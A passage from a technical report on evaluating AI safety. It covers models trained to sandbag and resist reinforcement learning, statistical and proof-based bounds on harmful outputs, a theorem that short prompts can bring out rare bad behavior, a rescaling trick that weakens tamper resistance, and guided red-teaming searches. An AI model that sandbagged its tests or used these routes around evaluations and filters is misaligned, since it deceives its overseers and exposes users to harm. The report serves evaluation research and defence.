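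Reinforcement learning has a more basic weakness, which is that it can't reward good answers the model never tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained 14-billion-weight models to underperform in this way, partly in a biology setup based on OpenAI's study. There, the model's accuracy fell during training that rewarded accuracy. On programming tasks, a model strongly trained to underperform stayed at its low level, while a weakly trained one improved.

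Fine-tuning on good examples undid the sandbagging in all these cases, within 10 steps in biology and about 100 in programming. The programming examples came from a smaller model, with the poor ones filtered out, so an evaluator may not always need a stronger model to provide them. Jang and colleagues had trained their models to resist. They also found that current frontier models can reason about holding back when they know enough about their training, but they didn't show that any of those models would resist successfully without being trained to.

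OpenAI tested gpt-oss mainly with reinforcement learning. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned it on another OpenAI model's successful solutions. This didn't improve its performance, which makes it less likely that gpt-oss was hiding hacking skills. They describe no such check for biology. Nothing suggests that gpt-oss was hiding skills there, but a developer repeating the test on a more capable model would have good reason to add the check.

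## Can harmful behavior be bounded by proof or by statistics?

Random sampling can put an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves on average, and exact calculation can do so for a single prompt with short answers. No known method gives a useful upper bound for every prompt someone could send to a general-purpose assistant. A product with a narrow purpose can come closer to such a bound if its provider controls the software around the model.

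### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a model gives harmful answers at a true rate p. The chance that n independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees n harmless answers can rule out every value of p that would have made such a clean run unlikely, say less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible comes from solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

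because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean answers, the tester can claim a rate below 1%. A claim of less than one in a million takes about 3 million clean answers.

The 95% confidence level means that a model whose true rate is above the bound would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test, so it need not be 95%.

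The general version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, also covers runs with failures. One harmful answer in 3 million raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in a million. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided form, which divides the 5% between an upper and a lower bound and needs about 3.7 million clean answers to support the same claim.

The example from the start of the report had 9,600 configurations. If all of them had true rates just above one in a million, a test with 3 million answers each would still pass about 480 of them by luck. To be 95% confident about all 9,600 at once, the tester can allow each test only 1/9,600 of the 5%:

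n = ln(9,600 / 0.05) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 12.2 million answers per configuration

That makes about 117 billion answers in total. The stricter standard only quadruples the number of answers needed per configuration, since n grows with the logarithm of the number of configurations. The total is large mostly because every configuration must be tested separately.

A tester could save money by picking a configuration at random for each answer. Three million answers with no harmful behavior would then bound the average rate of harmful answers across all configurations at one in a million. But a single configuration contributes only 1/9,600 of that average, so its rate could still be almost 1%. The next section covers better ways to choose which configurations to sample.

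### The inputs and the judge

The bound applies only to the inputs that the tester drew from. Three million answers to one prompt give a bound for that prompt. If the tester instead draws 3 million prompts at random from some population, the bound covers only the average rate of harmful answers over that population. Suppose one prompt in 10 million always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do. The average rate is then one in 10 million, and a run of 3 million samples would miss the bad prompt 74% of the time. A bound on the average therefore hardly constrains W(C), the audit's worst case.

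The tester also needs a clearly defined population to sample from. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing one. The tester defines a network of linked items, such as questions that could plausibly follow one another in a conversation, and the software turns random paths through the network into prompts. In one test, the vision model Qwen-VL gave incorrect and unsafe advice at least 90% of the time in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain.

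The software has to draw each prompt independently and from the same distribution, because the formula multiplies the probabilities of separate answers. The runs in AISI's July 2026 evaluation would fail this requirement, since some agents left messages that later agents used.

Judging errors matter more as the target rate falls. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the true rate could be twice the bound. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 50,000, then 3 million harmless answers will produce about 60 flags, and a person has to check each one before reporting that the run found no harmful answers. At the same error rate, 117 billion answers would produce about 2.3 million flags.

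### Forecasting the worst query

Inferring the behavior of very rare inputs from that of less rare ones would take less computation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries this with *elicitation probabilities*. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one answer to it shows the behavior, which is p(c, x) for a fixed configuration. Measuring it gives more information than a pass or a fail, because two queries can both fail to get a harmful answer on the first try even if one would succeed once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion.

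Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. A test set of 1,000 queries is enough to estimate Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) calls for a forecast. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores fall close to a straight line:

log(1/n) ≈ a × ψ(n) + b

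Here ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends the line to larger n. In terms of the original probabilities, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose that Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases would shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%. A tester who took one answer from each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing harmful.

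Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the models and test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

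Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that directly. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions in any wording. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method can also forecast a model's behavior across configurations. The team generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then measured how likely the model was to pick the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions, such as one about avoiding a shutdown. For questions where no system prompt in the test set had raised that probability above 0.5, the forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 0.14 on average. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide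 where to test further, though multiple-choice answers are weak evidence about what an agent would do.

These forecasts have no confidence level, and they depend on the line continuing beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three powers of ten, while a popular service handles billions of queries a day. The forecasts would also miss a backdoor triggered by one particular string if the test set didn't contain that string. The method assumes that later queries come from the same population as the test queries, but attackers adjust their queries to the model. Jones and colleagues didn't test how accurate the forecasts are when this happens.

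### Searching the tree of possible answers

A tester with access to the model's probabilities doesn't have to rely on random samples. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches on each possible next token. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful answers would give p(c, x) exactly, but the tree is far too large to search completely. The total probability of the harmful answers found in a partial search is still a lower bound on p(c, x), with no sampling error.

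Nazeri and colleagues calculated their guaranteed minimum probabilities this way. To guide the search, they compared the network's internal activity on examples of harmful and harmless answers, then explored branches that were both fairly probable and close to the harmful pattern. They counted only the harmful answers they found, using each answer's exact probability, so a poor comparison would make the search less productive but couldn't make the guaranteed minimum wrong. In one experiment, they found an unlikely token that led to harmful answers when the model sampled it.

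Plain sampling with the same budget, 1,000 tokens per setting, found nothing harmful for any of the four prompts. For the prompt whose guaranteed minimum was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, sampling gave an upper bound of 26%, so the true rate could be anywhere in between.

The lower bounds also can't show which settings are safer. For a question about robbing a bank, the bound was 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ at temperature 0.4, 5 × 10⁻⁸ at 0.6 and 9 × 10⁻⁷ at 0.8. These differences may reflect only how much the search found at each temperature.

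Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, also add up the safe answers, which gives a bound from above. If the search has confirmed harmful answers with a total probability of V and safe answers with a total of S, then

V ≤ p(c, x) ≤ 1 − S

In their example, a toy model answers a request to list some files by writing a command, and any command that deletes files counts as harmful. BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished text. After eight runs of the network, it has found safe commands with a total probability of 58% and one harmful command with a probability of 9%. The remaining 33% is undecided, so the chance of a harmful command is between 9% and 42%. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order could resolve every text above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the network.

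BEAVER tested whether five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, would leak email addresses, write insecure code or continue a text in a toxic way. Each of these tasks had 300 prompts, which combined a test request with a jailbreak-style system prompt. BEAVER classed a prompt as risky if it could prove that more than 10% of the answers would break the rule, and as safe if it could prove that no more than 10% would. The table shows the results for toxic text.

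| Model | Proved risky | Proved safe | Undecided | Average bounds on the toxic share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 9% to 32% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 21% to 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 61% to 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 68% to 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 76% to 98% |

The 300 prompts are a random sample from a much larger population, so the number of risky ones also gives a Clopper–Pearson bound for that population. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the email prompts, 27% of the code prompts and 14% of the toxicity prompts are risky for every model. BEAVER also proved 142 of the 300 toxicity prompts safe for Qwen3-4B, so at least about 41% of the toxicity population is safe for that model by the same 10% standard. Chaudhary and colleagues also combined BEAVER with their own sampling language and found that Qwen3-4B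 had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

Even the best average upper bound in the table, 32%, is far above one in a million. Upper bounds are harder to tighten than lower ones because the search can often classify an answer as harmful at the first harmful phrase, but can confirm that an answer is safe only when it ends. To reach an upper bound of one in a million, the search would have to confirm safe answers that together have 99.9999% of the total probability. If a model typically gives the token it picks a probability of 0.7, a particular 32-token answer has a probability of about 1 in 90,000, and a particular 300-token answer about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷. The search would have to list more than 10⁴⁶ of these 300-token answers. BEAVER's tests used answers of at most 32 tokens, and its bounds hold only at temperature 1.

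Models that reason before answering add another difficulty, because BEAVER's bound covers only the answers that follow one particular chain of reasoning. Two such models often drafted secure code in their reasoning, but BEAVER proved the final answer risky after 22% of those drafts in one model and 49% in the other. A tester who read only the reasoning would have missed these risks.

Of these methods, only plain sampling and BEAVER's single-prompt calculation put an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers, and neither covers prompts that the tester left out.

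### A theorem about untested prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring out any behavior that training has made rare but not removed. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text, P₊, and a badly behaved one, P₋:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt, which can be tiny but must be above zero. Every sentence has a behavior score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the average score of text from P₋ must stay below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. The two sources must also remain distinguishable. When P₋ writes a text, the log-probability of each new sentence must on average be higher under P₋ than under P₊ by more than some number β.

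The proof uses Bayes' rule. A prompt s is evidence about which source is producing the text, and it changes the odds of P₋ against P₊ to

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Now let P₋ write the prompt. Each sentence multiplies the odds by e^β or more on average, so the odds grow exponentially and the model's answers become almost the same as those of P₋. To bring the average score below γ + ε, the prompt needs a length in sentences of

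(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Suppose α is one in 100 million and β is 5. Each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by about 148, so four sentences raise them from 1 in 100 million to almost 5 to 1. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 4.4, so five sentences are enough. If safety training made α a million times smaller, an attacker would need only about three more sentences.

Other defenses also force the attacker to write a longer prompt, but they don't rule out an attack. A protective system prompt increases the required length roughly in proportion to its own. If the provider generates 1,000 answers and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only one or two more sentences when β is 5. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them.

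Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B Chat. They couldn't extract a real P₋ from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used the copy's text to prompt the original. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, and a protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment tested behaviors from a set of personality and opinion tests, such as agreeableness, so it is only indirect evidence about dangerous requests.

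The theorem is a problem for testers who group system prompts by purpose and try a few wordings from each group. If its assumptions hold, adding a few sentences to a system prompt can take a model from almost never misbehaving to misbehaving most of the time. In that case, good results with the tested wordings don't limit how often the model could misbehave with the others.

But the theorem's assumptions may not hold for every model. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but it is a much stronger assumption that one part stays bad under every prompt and remains distinguishable however long the text becomes. A model could also learn to treat a user's writing as no evidence about how the assistant behaves. Both parts would then assign the user's text about the same probability, β would be close to zero, and the theorem would no longer guarantee a prompt of any practical length. Current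 models probably don't do this perfectly, since jailbreaks work on them, but the theorem doesn't rule out a model that does.

The theorem also applies only to behavior the model already has. A prompt can't shift weight to a source that gives instructions for making a weapon if the model never learned them. Wolf and colleagues add that a limit on prompt length could protect a model in theory. Their results cover models with fixed weights and don't apply to a system in which other software can reject the model's answer.

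### Guarantees that hold for many prompts, or for all

One such piece of software is a detector that reads each request and blocks harmful ones. An attacker can try to fool it by changing a few words. *Randomized smoothing* limits how much these changes can affect the verdict. The detector judges many copies of the request, each with different tokens randomly hidden or replaced, and the system uses the average verdict.

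Suppose the software hides each token with a probability of 90%, and the detector classifies 90% of the altered copies as harmful. An attacker who substitutes two tokens affects only the copies in which at least one of them stays visible, which is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. At least 71% of the copies are therefore still classified as harmful, and the system blocks the request if its threshold is 50%. At that threshold, the guarantee holds for up to four substituted tokens.

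*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calculates tighter guarantees of this kind. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens per request. It covered an average of 6.41 for a detector based on Llama-3-8B, where the attacker could alter only text added at the end. These numbers are small because a longer edit can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which the detector should allow. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request, or anything the model does after the detector lets a request through.

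*Domain certification* gives a bound for every possible prompt, but only for a product with a narrow subject. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, add a second, much smaller language model, called the guide. Its developers train it from scratch on text about the product's subject alone, and it never sees the user's prompt. The main model L writes an answer y of N tokens to the prompt x. The system then compares the probability of that answer under L with its probability under the guide G, and accepts the answer only if

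L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where k sets how strict the check is. If the answer fails, L tries again, up to T times in total, and after that the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows in two steps. On any one try, the system can return y only if y passes the check, so the chance of returning it is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). With T tries, the chance is at most T times as large:

probability of returning y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y), for every prompt x

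The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no jailbreak can raise the limit. Suppose k is 5, T is 1, and the guide gives each of the 20 tokens in an off-topic answer a probability of 1 in 4,096 (2⁻¹²). The limit is then 2⁻¹⁴⁰, or about 10⁻⁴². If the guide gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 1 in 16, the limit is more than 1 and so doesn't restrict that answer.

This doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues' theorem. A prompt can still shift L toward its bad component, but the guide doesn't receive the prompt as input, and the system discards answers to which the guide assigns too low a probability.

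L doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the formula either, so the same limit holds for any system prompt, temperature or fine-tuned version of L, provided that the check uses the probabilities from which the software actually drew the answer. A badly chosen configuration would make the system decline more often, but it couldn't raise the limit.

Emde and colleagues tested a medical question-answering system that used Llama-3-8B and a guide with 184 million weights. They set the check so that no answer in an off-topic test set could have a probability above ε.

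| Limit on each off-topic answer in the test set (ε) | Score on medical questions |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The score falls because the check also rejects some correct medical answers. Emde and colleagues suggest, as an example of a reasonable target, an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one such answer a year. That is close to the strictest row of the table, so this medical system would probably lose much of its usefulness at that target. Each extra try also requires the main model to generate another answer.

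The limit applies to each forbidden answer separately. Bounding the total probability of a forbidden answer would require adding up the limits for all of them, and nobody can list them all. If there were a trillion forbidden answers, each with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the limits would add up to 100, which is useless as a bound on a probability. This is a serious gap for an audit because a user who wants harmful instructions will accept any wording.

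The guide also can't detect when an answer doesn't suit the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot whose guide accepts "Once a year", which is right for a question about filing taxes but wrong for one about how often to shower. They also expect the guide to have trouble distinguishing similar sentences with opposite meanings. A guide can keep a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but it can't reliably stop dangerous medical advice. A general-purpose assistant has no narrow subject to train a guide on, so its guide would have to assign a high probability to helpful text about chemistry or programming and a low one to harmful text on the same subjects, which is most of the original problem.

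The guarantee holds only if the provider controls the serving system, so that it can run the guide on every answer and keep customers from changing k and T. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the main model can run it without the guide.

### Does removing information guarantee resistance?

For open weights, a guarantee would have to come from the weights themselves. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* proves that the absence of information about a dangerous subject in a model doesn't guarantee that the model needs many steps of fine-tuning to learn it.

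The proof measures information as *mutual information*, which is zero when knowing one thing gives no help in predicting another. The counterexample is a model with a single weight, a. Its input x is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model's output is a × x. The developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer. An attacker then fine-tunes it to reduce the squared error

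L(a) = ½ (a − 1)²

The slope of L at a = 0 is −1, so one training step with a step size of 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is then right every time. Any guarantee based only on the absence of information has to hold for this model too, so it can't ensure resistance beyond a single step. This limit applies even if the developer filtered out all the harmful training data, because a starts at 0 and only harmful data changes it.

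The model recovers so quickly because it still receives x in a form that makes the task easy. Resistance can also differ between models that give identical outputs. Suppose the output is a × b × x. With a = 0 and b = 1, one step again restores the skill. With both weights at 0, the slope is zero in every direction, so ordinary gradient descent never changes them. Both versions output 0 for every input, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them.

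An attacker can make a similar change to a large language model by multiplying one set of weights in its attention layers by a constant and dividing another set by the same constant. The outputs stay the same, apart from rounding, but fine-tuning follows a different path. The paper applies this change to the filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, then fine-tunes them for 293 steps on questions about hazardous biology. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

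| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled before the attack | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to slow the attack | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling needs one pass over the affected weights and no training data. It removed the filtered model's apparent resistance on the training questions and more than half of it on the new questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it look about as resistant as the filtered one.

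The paper concludes that filtering may do little or nothing for tamper resistance. That goes beyond its evidence, which is three short runs of one kind of attack. A 6-point gap on new questions also remained, although results varied by about 5 points between runs. O'Brien and colleagues' attack lasted about 10,000 steps and used scientific documents, and nobody has reported whether rescaling would speed it up. The experiment does show that testing resistance only on the weights as released can miss a faster attack that needs almost no preparation.

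The proof doesn't settle whether filtering or unlearning helps in practice, and it doesn't rule out a guarantee on some other basis. Such a guarantee would have to limit how much progress an attacker can make at each step of fine-tuning, even if the attacker rescales the weights first.

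## Which configurations should an evaluation test?

No proof covers every configuration of a general-purpose assistant, so evaluators have to choose some to test and will know less about the others. They can test the defaults, draw configurations at random, cover every combination of a few settings, or search for the worst configuration they can find. Evaluators can answer different questions with these methods, as shown here for the example with 9,600 configurations.

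| Method | Configurations tested | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults only | 1 | How does the model behave when nobody changes anything? |
| Random draws, all configurations equally likely | 300, say | What share of configurations is faulty? |
| Random draws, weighted by use | 300, say | How often do users encounter harmful behavior? |
| Covering array | At least 40 for pairs of settings, 200 for triples | Does some combination of two or three settings cause harm? |
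| Guided search | As many as the budget allows | How bad a configuration can a determined person find? |

Testing a model at its default settings takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but it may make the model look safer than it is under other settings. Lin and colleagues suspect that safety training overfits to the defaults.

### What 300 random draws can find

Suppose that 1% of the configurations, or 96 of them, are faulty. A tester who makes 300 independent draws has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one faulty configuration, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

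An adversary needs only one faulty configuration, and can tell others which one it is. If only one of the 9,600 is faulty, 300 random draws have about a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the tester would have to try 9,120 different configurations.

These figures also assume that the tester notices the fault whenever they draw a faulty configuration. If the 96 faulty configurations give a harmful answer only one time in ten, and the tester takes one answer from each configuration drawn, the chance of seeing a harmful answer falls from 95% to 26%.

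Sampling every configuration with equal probability is right for estimating how many are faulty, but it counts a combination that nobody uses as much as one that serves millions of people. To estimate how much harm users encounter, a tester should sample configurations in proportion to their use.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI uses Deployment Simulation, a method from Williams and colleagues in which an unreleased model continues real conversations and another model checks the replies for misbehavior. After the release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real traffic to see how well the simulation predicted misbehavior.

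OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) covers 20 kinds of misbehavior. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 messages would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation by Williams and colleagues predicted behavior rates about as well overall as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. It did help where behavior changed most, coming closer for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The team had revised these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the results.

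Most of the large errors came from the simulation. Williams and colleagues established this by having GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again inside the simulator. The users' messages were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and websites that keep changing, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be dangerous. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools for 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A judge model then picked which session in a pair was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no extra resources, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when that model had access to the original session,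 a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still produce 5,000 cases in a billion messages. In the GPT-5.4 study, the minimum rate was higher, about 1 in 35,000, for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had thought to look for. This figure assumes that the automated audit notices any new behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample.

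Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for it. Suppose a risky group makes up a share w of traffic, with a misbehavior rate of r in that group and s elsewhere. The overall rate is

w × r + (1 − w) × s

If w is 1%, an ordinary sample of 10,000 conversations includes about 100 from the risky group. A tester can instead sample 5,000 conversations from that group to measure r far more precisely, and still give r a weight of only 1% in the average. For a worst-case audit, r is more useful than the average.

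This approach would also work for groups of configurations if OpenAI included API traffic and replayed each conversation with the customer's system prompt and tools. It wouldn't work for a configuration that no customer has used yet, because there would be no conversations to replay.

Outside auditors don't have access to the private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published. With 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

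Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When the checking model wasn't given it, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance. An auditor can therefore get a rough idea of a chatbot's common failures from public data, but WildChat's old chats are a poor guide to how agents behave with current tools.

### How a covering array works

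A covering array has strength t if it includes every combination of values for every set of t settings. Here is one of strength 2 for three settings with two values each.

| Test | System prompt | Web access | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral | Off | Low |
| 2 | Neutral | On | High |
| 3 | Stresses efficiency | Off | High |
| 4 | Stresses efficiency | On | Low |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of settings, so four tests cover every pair, while testing every configuration would take eight. But none of the four tests combines the efficiency prompt, web access and high effort, so they will miss any harm that requires all three.

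The reduction is much greater with more settings. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2018) gives a formula for the size of the smallest pairwise array when every setting has two values. By that formula, the earlier example of a 40-sentence prompt with two wordings per sentence needs only nine of its 1.1 trillion versions to include every pair of wordings.

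The smallest possible array depends on the settings with the most values. The 9,600-configuration example has 8 types of system prompt, 5 sets of tools, 5 languages, 4 temperatures, 4 effort levels and 3 precisions. Covering every pair of a prompt and a tool set takes at least 8 × 5 = 40 tests. Covering every triple of a prompt, a tool set and a language takes at least 8 × 5 × 5 = 200.

For pairs, 40 tests are also enough. Number five of the prompts p = 0 to 4 and the tool sets t = 0 to 4. For each of the 25 combinations of p and t, choose the other settings with these formulas, keeping only the remainder after division by 5:

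language = p + t, temperature = 2p + t, effort = 3p + t, precision = 4p + t

The numbers in any two columns determine p and t, so each pair of numbers appears exactly once in those columns. Where a setting has fewer than five values, the tester replaces the spare numbers with any of its actual values. The tester runs five tests for each of the other three prompts, using every tool set and language once and every value of the remaining settings at least once. The total is 25 + 15 = 40 tests.

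An array of this size is only modestly better than random draws at covering pairs. In the example, 40 random configurations would cover about 79% of the 343 pairs of values on average. Sarkar and Colbourn found that random tests at first cover new combinations almost as quickly as chosen ones, but fall behind when few combinations remain uncovered, so they start with random tests and then add chosen ones. An evaluator who has already drawn configurations at random can likewise add chosen ones to cover the remaining pairs.

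The guarantee is more valuable for triples of settings. Suppose harm occurs only with one combination of prompt, tool set and language, which 48 configurations share. Then 300 random draws would miss all of them 22% of the time, while a three-way array always includes at least one.

Restricting which settings customers can combine can make the array larger, even though it reduces the number of possible configurations. If customers can adjust the temperature only when effort is "none", each prompt needs three tests for the non-default temperatures and three more for the higher effort levels, because no single test can cover both. The minimum number of tests needed to cover every allowed pair of settings rises from 40 to 48.

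### Evidence from software faults

Covering arrays are worth using if most failures depend on only a few settings. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reviewed the evidence for this in ordinary software. Of 342 US recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had enough detail to show what triggered the fault. Testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of those faults, and the most complex one took four conditions together to trigger.

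More than 70% of the documented failures in a web browser and a web server took only one or two conditions to trigger, and none took more than six. Pairwise tests did less well on planning software for a NASA spacecraft, finding over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interface.

NIST, the US standards agency, concludes that testing every combination of values for any four to six settings can give very strong assurance. In the 9,600-configuration example, four-way coverage would take at least 800 tests, and six-way coverage would take all 9,600 because there are only six settings.

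This evidence is biased because fault records contain only failures that someone noticed and explained. A failure that needs eight unusual conditions is less likely to get into the records. Kuhn and colleagues also assume that each setting has few distinct values and that failures don't depend on complex sequences of events, but these assumptions often don't hold for language models.

A system prompt is free text, so the "8 types" in the example are groups that a tester made up. Kuhn and colleagues accept such groups for continuous quantities, where it is often reasonable to assume that nearby values behave alike. That assumption is much riskier for prompts. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on three lines about tone and engagement, and a tester could easily have put prompts with and without those lines in the same group. Testing only the harmless version would then have been enough to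 count the group as covered in an array.

The assumption about sequences doesn't hold for agents, because an agent's tool calls depend on earlier results, and two runs with identical settings can take different paths. The array covers the settings at the start of a run but not the order of later events.

A model's answers to the same request can also vary at random. Cody, Lanus and colleagues warn in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) that faults in machine learning may not reproduce, so testing each combination once may not be enough. For a 95% chance of seeing harm that occurs in 5% of answers, a tester needs 59 answers to each request from each configuration, or 2,360 per request across the 40-test array. For harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers, the tester needs about 120,000 per request across the array.

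Critics have argued that coverage doesn't predict errors in neural networks, and that coverage measures are weak against adversarial inputs. Cody and colleagues answered the claim about errors with a network trained to read upright handwritten digits. On digits rotated by 45 degrees, the network was right 49% of the time when every pair of features in the image had appeared in its training data, and 18% of the time when at least one pair had not. In early experiments, however, the relationship between coverage and accuracy disappeared when they left out one of their four features. Similarly, an audit's coverage can fail to predict harmful behavior if its list of settings omits one that affects that behavior.

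Evaluators may be able to predict the results for larger combinations instead of testing them. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) distorted images and text in one or two ways at a time, for example by blurring or brightening a picture. If three distortions act independently, and a model is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under each one alone, it should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. Distortions often interact, so the team trained a second model on the results for single distortions and pairs.

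The method's forecasts of overall accuracy under three or four distortions were off by less than 7%, and it needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the tested model. Arif and colleagues tested only classifiers, not chat models. An accurate forecast of average performance could miss a single very harmful configuration, so in an audit such forecasts would be more useful for deciding which configurations to search than for ruling out harmful ones.

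### Searching for bad behavior

In a guided search, each result determines what to try next, so the search can find rare failures that random draws and small arrays would probably miss. Nöther and colleagues' search edited an agent's files until the agent acted maliciously, and *TamperBench* used software to choose the settings for each new attack. Evaluators can also use a guided search to look for bad conversations within one configuration.

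*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, August 2026) builds on an auditing program called BLOOM, which takes a one-sentence description of an unwanted behavior. An auditor model then writes scenarios, plays the user in a conversation with the tested model, and scores the result from 0 to 10. To account for cheating, the score is lower if the auditor simply told the model to misbehave.

WILT adds two kinds of guidance. The auditor sees which of its earlier conversations scored highest and revises its strategy. WILT also changes how the tested model's software picks each token, using the score

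log p(token) + β × log q(token)

Here p is the model's ordinary probability for the token, and q is its probability after an instruction to show the behavior and a short prefill. A higher β pushes the answer further toward the behavior, and β = 0 gives ordinary sampling. A floor removes tokens for which p is too low.

Skapars and Manino tested four models for eight behaviors, including racial bias, strategic deception and encouragement of self-harm. With the same computing time, WILT got higher scores than plain BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behavior. For self-harm encouragement by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score was 51% of the maximum with BLOOM and 100% with WILT. These percentages measure how strongly the conversations showed the behavior, not how often users would encounter it.

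Better searching also changed how the models compared. In tests with plain BLOOM, Qwen3.5-4B looked more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on encouraging self-harm, giving dangerous medical advice and reinforcing users' delusions. In tests with WILT, the two models were equally unsafe on all three.

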